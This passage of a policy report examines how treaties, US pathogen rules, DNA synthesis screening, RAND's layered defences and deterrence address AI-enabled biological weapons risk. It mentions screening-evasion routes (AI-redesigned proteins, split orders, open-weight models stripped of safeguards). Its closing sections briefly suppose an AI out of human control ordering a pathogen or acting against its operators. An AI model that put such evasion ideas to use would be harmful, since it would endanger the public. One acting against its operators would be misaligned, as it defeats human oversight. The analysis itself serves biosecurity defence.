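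In November 2026 OpenAI proposed an industry-wide limit that would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*. It suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. This would give inspectors something to measure besides chips, although perplexity is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

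OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September, and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. A company can therefore pause for a while without a treaty or a threat of sabotage, but it will be reluctant to pause for long if its rivals continue. A binding limit on both American and Chinese developers would remove much of that disadvantage, but in September the two governments committed only to talks and an incident channel.

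## Can the frameworks built for biological threats absorb AI risk?

Biological controls look more promising than nuclear ones for dealing with private misuse of AI. Governments designed them for a technology used in thousands of ordinary laboratories, where a dangerous project can be small and look like legitimate research. AI has the same features. The same four tests of legal scope, control point, detection and response apply here.

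### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and nearly every state is now a member. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that can't be justified for peaceful or protective purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

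The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of forbidden organisms. It restricts them by purpose, so a state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a weapon designed with AI is as illegal as one made from a natural strain, even though the drafters did not foresee AI.

The treaty is less clear about work done only on a computer. A government that used AI to design a pathogen for war would arguably have begun to develop a weapon, even if it never made the pathogen. But a general-purpose AI model is neither a biological agent nor a means of delivering one, so a developer doesn't breach the ban by building or publishing it. The treaty also binds only governments, which must pass their own laws to stop companies and individuals from making biological weapons.

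### A treaty without inspectors

When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections, and Western governments, which saw little military value in biological weapons, did not insist on them. Inspections would have been difficult anyway. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, and a government could destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and regrow it from a small sample. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret programme, which included the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk.

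In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may hold a veto. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, proposed strengthening these investigations and having like-minded governments penalise violators together, which would avoid the veto.

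In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis for the US National Defense University, that AI could search genetic data for signs of unusual engineering. In the second part, they warned that a state could also use AI to work out what a monitoring system would miss. More than a year after the speech, no working system seems to be public.

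Even a good software system could flag a suspicious laboratory but not establish whether it was breaking the treaty. That depends on the purpose of the work, and somebody would have to visit and ask questions to determine it. Without inspectors, an alert would strengthen other members' suspicions, but their recourse would still be the Security Council.

### Lists of dangerous pathogens

National rules are stricter, but they are mostly based on lists of pathogens, toxins or experiments. In the United States, a laboratory that holds any of several dozen named pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and its staff must pass security checks. Separate rules for the most worrying dual-use research have traditionally applied to listed pathogens and listed types of experiment, such as making a virus spread more easily. The government has enforced these rules mainly by attaching conditions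 to research grants.

The White House issued a new policy on high-risk biology in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article by Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, that sets out the policy's principles. Under these principles, some research is too risky to pursue at all, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting them.

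This kind of control meets the four tests fairly well for a known virus in a university freezer. The law names the virus, the sample and the grant are control points, officials can inspect the laboratory, and losing its funding would badly hurt the university. AI makes each of these conditions less reliable.

A list of dangerous organisms can include only known ones. AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria show that a working virus no longer has to come from nature, and a dangerous new one would not be listed until someone recognised the danger. Much of the design work also happens on a computer, so there is no sample to register. Rules enforced by withdrawing funding would not affect someone who downloads an open-source design tool and works without a grant.

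One remedy is to regulate sequences by what they do, whatever organism they resemble. In a Nature article summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, the virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey call for dual-use rules that reflect the risks of new technologies such as AI. But with a list, a scientist can look up a name and get a definite answer. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do is a research problem, and regulators who guessed too cautiously could hold up harmless work.

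Governments could also restrict the tools and data. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that open biological tools and data worry her more than drug companies' tools and data, which are already private. She suggests tiered access, in which legitimate scientists could still use the data most open to misuse. That might work for new datasets, but nobody can take back the ones people have already copied.

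### How DNA screening works

Synthetic DNA is the closest biological equivalent of enriched uranium, because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody turns it into physical genetic material. Many laboratories buy that material from specialist companies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

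In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers usually screen orders. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of an order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it. Many suppliers have agreed to follow a common protocol, but it is voluntary. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that doesn't.

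AI weakens screening that relies on comparison with known threats. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior American policymakers, cites a 2025 study in Science in which Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins. Most commercial screening programs failed to recognise the new genetic sequences. The Commission states that the redesigned proteins kept their function, but Wittmann's team had judged this only by computer, without laboratory tests. The team also supplied software patches that greatly improved detection. The study therefore shows that suppliers need to keep updating their software, but not that AI has made screening useless.

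### The American rules of autumn 2026

The US government's 2024 framework already told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers could choose their own screening software and had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Stricter requirements were due on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to catch sequences by their function as well as by their resemblance to sequences on a list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out eleven days before the deadline that the government had still not issued the promised guidance.

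On 5 November the White House replaced the framework with a new national policy, which comes fully into force in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, explains the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

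The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening software by trying to evade it. Until now, suppliers have largely vouched for their own screening. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, a new machine must not run any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

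The policy meets the four tests much better than the voluntary system did, but only for part of the market. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A supplier that serves both publicly and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but one with only privately funded customers has little reason to.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a *Science* article in which several biologists named other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could avoid detection by buying short pieces from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Scientists can also modify an organism without ordering its whole genome. Drew Endy of Stanford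 University doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work, but still calls verified screening real progress.

Congress could extend the screening rules to every DNA supplier. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Tom Cotton that would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen all orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and have NIST test the screening software against AI-designed sequences. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, reported in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Screening by DNA suppliers costs AI companies little, which may explain some of their support. But according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening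 and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of the companies that make the DNA also signed the letter.

How much screening would help depends on the weakest supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio says that by 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have about a 72% chance of being caught. An attacker who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid that risk, so Sentinel also wants to keep outsiders uncertain about which suppliers would let an order through.

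The US rules don't apply abroad, but foreign suppliers may have to follow them to sell to American researchers. Hopkins (2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*) thinks this could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

### RAND's nine layers

Because someone can get round any one of these controls, RAND researchers proposed using many at once. RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026), whose lead author is Guerra, has nine measures:

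- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open-source models, and access programmes and platforms that let only approved users reach sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of products and customers for materials that could go into a weapon.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks.
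- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or skill, but a state or a well-funded group can usually find another source. Against these attackers, RAND therefore puts more weight on raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught. Sharing warning signs helps in both cases, because purchases or conversations that look harmless separately may look alarming together.

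Guerra and her colleagues planned for events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. In a RAND podcast (2026), she described three ways AI could contribute: helping people acquire a weapon, get past controls on materials, or design something new. Access limits mainly address the first, and screening the second. The third is harder to address because a new pathogen might evade screening and existing vaccines, so it is also worth investing in early warning and a fast medical response.

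Layered safeguards work best if they fail independently. Suppose four safeguards each stop half of all attackers. If their failures are unrelated, only about 6% of attackers get past all four. But suppose three of the four work only while the attacker uses a model that a company runs and monitors. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model avoids all three, and half of such attackers get past the fourth. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that users can remove such a model's safeguards cheaply. DNA screening would still work against these attackers, which makes it more valuable than its listing as one of nine measures suggests.

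RAND also warns that some safeguards will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, so governments may still have time. But the strategy needs companies and agencies to share information they now keep to themselves, and nobody has the authority to make them all share it.

### The Commission's brief on AI

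The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) added AI to the Commission's list of technologies that the government should invest in to prevent pandemics. The brief recommends using AI to spot unusual disease patterns, develop treatments and trace the source of an outbreak. It also recommends secure facilities for testing AI models, and marking AI-designed sequences so that investigators can trace them.

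The brief points out that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model. It proposes that the government share information about biological threats with AI companies, and that the companies give agencies access to their advanced models.

Its account of the danger relies partly on trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon when they had AI. Those trials tested only written plans, and the large laboratory trial of 2025 found a much smaller and less certain benefit. The case for its recommendations doesn't depend on the size of that benefit, because better disease surveillance would also help against a natural pandemic.

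### Can nuclear threats deter a biological attack?

The United States has long left open whether it would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall (2026), who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, questions that policy in *AI and the New Age of Bioweapons*, a Foreign Affairs essay that Dnes.bg published in Bulgarian. She recalls that the 2018 nuclear review allowed for nuclear use against "non-nuclear strategic threats", which officials understood to include biological attacks. The 2022 review kept some of the ambiguity.

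She argues that this doctrine no longer suits the threat, if it ever did, because AI and biotechnology are putting dangerous pathogens within reach of people outside secret state laboratories. In one of her scenarios, a terrorist group with minimal skills uses an AI model without safeguards and hires remote laboratories to produce a new strain of bird flu. The group has no capital city to threaten, and the government of the country where it operates may know nothing about it. A nuclear threat would be irrelevant to the group, and carrying it out would kill people who had nothing to do with the attack.

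Her argument applies less to states. A government that considered releasing a pathogen would still have to think about retaliation, nuclear or otherwise. It would also risk infecting its own population, a risk that has probably discouraged states as much as any threat.

Sherwood-Randall also doubts that the United States can get other countries to hold back from AI-enabled biotechnology. During the Cold War, allies gave up having their own nuclear weapons in return for American nuclear protection. No such bargain is available for this technology, because every country wants the medicines and crops it can produce. In June 2026 the Trump administration suddenly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which cut off foreign users, including allies. It later reversed them, but she expects the episode to encourage other countries to build their own models.

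### Why attribution matters

Investigators have to establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate before they can name a culprit, and a threat to punish an attacker depends on both steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values the gain from a secret biological attack at 10 and the loss from retaliation at 100. It has reason to hold back if it thinks the chance of being identified is above 10%. If AI helped it disguise the pathogen and cut that chance from 20% to 5%, the same threat would no longer deter it.

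The record on attribution is discouraging. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to settle on its main suspect, a government scientist who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense found in a second paper that attribution has improved since 2001 but that the United States is still not fully ready. The Commission also warned that AI might design agents that evade existing attribution methods.

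Experts disagree about how far technology can help. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, in a Georgetown University journal, argues that genetically engineered weapons would be nearly impossible to deter because they would be so varied and hard to detect and trace. A more hopeful summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, from the laboratory's centre for security research (CGSR, 2026), reports that AI can help with detection, attribution and rapid drug development. It concludes that the technologies for a strong defence are now largely available, but that nobody has yet combined them into a working system.

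Sherwood-Randall's own proposal, developed with Michael McQuade in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), is to convince attackers that a biological weapon would achieve little because the country would detect it early, trace it and contain it. The report calls for nationwide monitoring of wastewater and genetic material, a reference library of the traces that different laboratories leave in engineered organisms, and reserve capacity to make treatments in an emergency.

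This is a sensible way to reduce deaths, but it may deter fewer people than the name implies. A state that wants a military advantage might give up if it expected the victim to recover quickly, whereas a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible might still prefer a contained attack to none. Resilience also needs steady funding, and Sherwood-Randall writes that the Trump administration largely dismantled an international warning network in 2025. She served in the administration that expanded the network, so she is hardly a neutral judge.

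### How far the biological tools reach

The table judges each instrument as it stood in late 2026.

| Instrument | Legal scope | Control point | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Covers weapons work by states, with or without AI | None | No inspectors | Weak, because of the Security Council veto |
| US pathogen and dual-use rules | Mostly listed pathogens and funded research | Samples and grants | Good in registered laboratories | Strong against institutions, weak against people outside them |
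| US rules on DNA orders | Federally funded buyers | Synthetic DNA and new benchtop machines | Good for known sequences, less certain for AI-designed ones | Loss of funding, and reports to the FBI |
| Deterrence | Any attacker | None | Depends on attribution | Stronger against states than small groups |

Together, these instruments could absorb a good deal of AI-enabled biological risk. Screening is the best fit because the supplier doesn't need to know whether a person, a chatbot or a specialised design tool wrote the sequence. It would even help if an AI system out of human control tried to order a pathogen, provided the supplier checked that a real and legitimate customer was behind the order. That check will get harder as scientists let AI agents do their purchasing. The main gap is that no law covers every supplier.

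These frameworks are of little use against AI risks outside biology, because each depends on an organism, a laboratory or a disease. Screening DNA orders would not stop a cyberattack on a power grid or a ruler who replaces soldiers and police with obedient machines. If a government gradually handed its decisions to software, wastewater monitoring would not detect it. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on hostile purposes would not help either, since the officials involved might have good intentions.

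Some of the methods could transfer even where the laws don't. Checking customers before a sale works for computing power as well as for DNA, and the American chip rule of November 2026 already relies on it. Deterrence by resilience has a counterpart in backup systems for electricity and water. *Deterrence by Resilience* also recommends federal regulation of AI models and automated laboratories above set levels of computing power and biological ability, with tests before release and incident reports afterwards. A regulator could later extend these powers to other dangers, but it would need new tests, because a model without knowledge of virology could still act against its operators' instructions.
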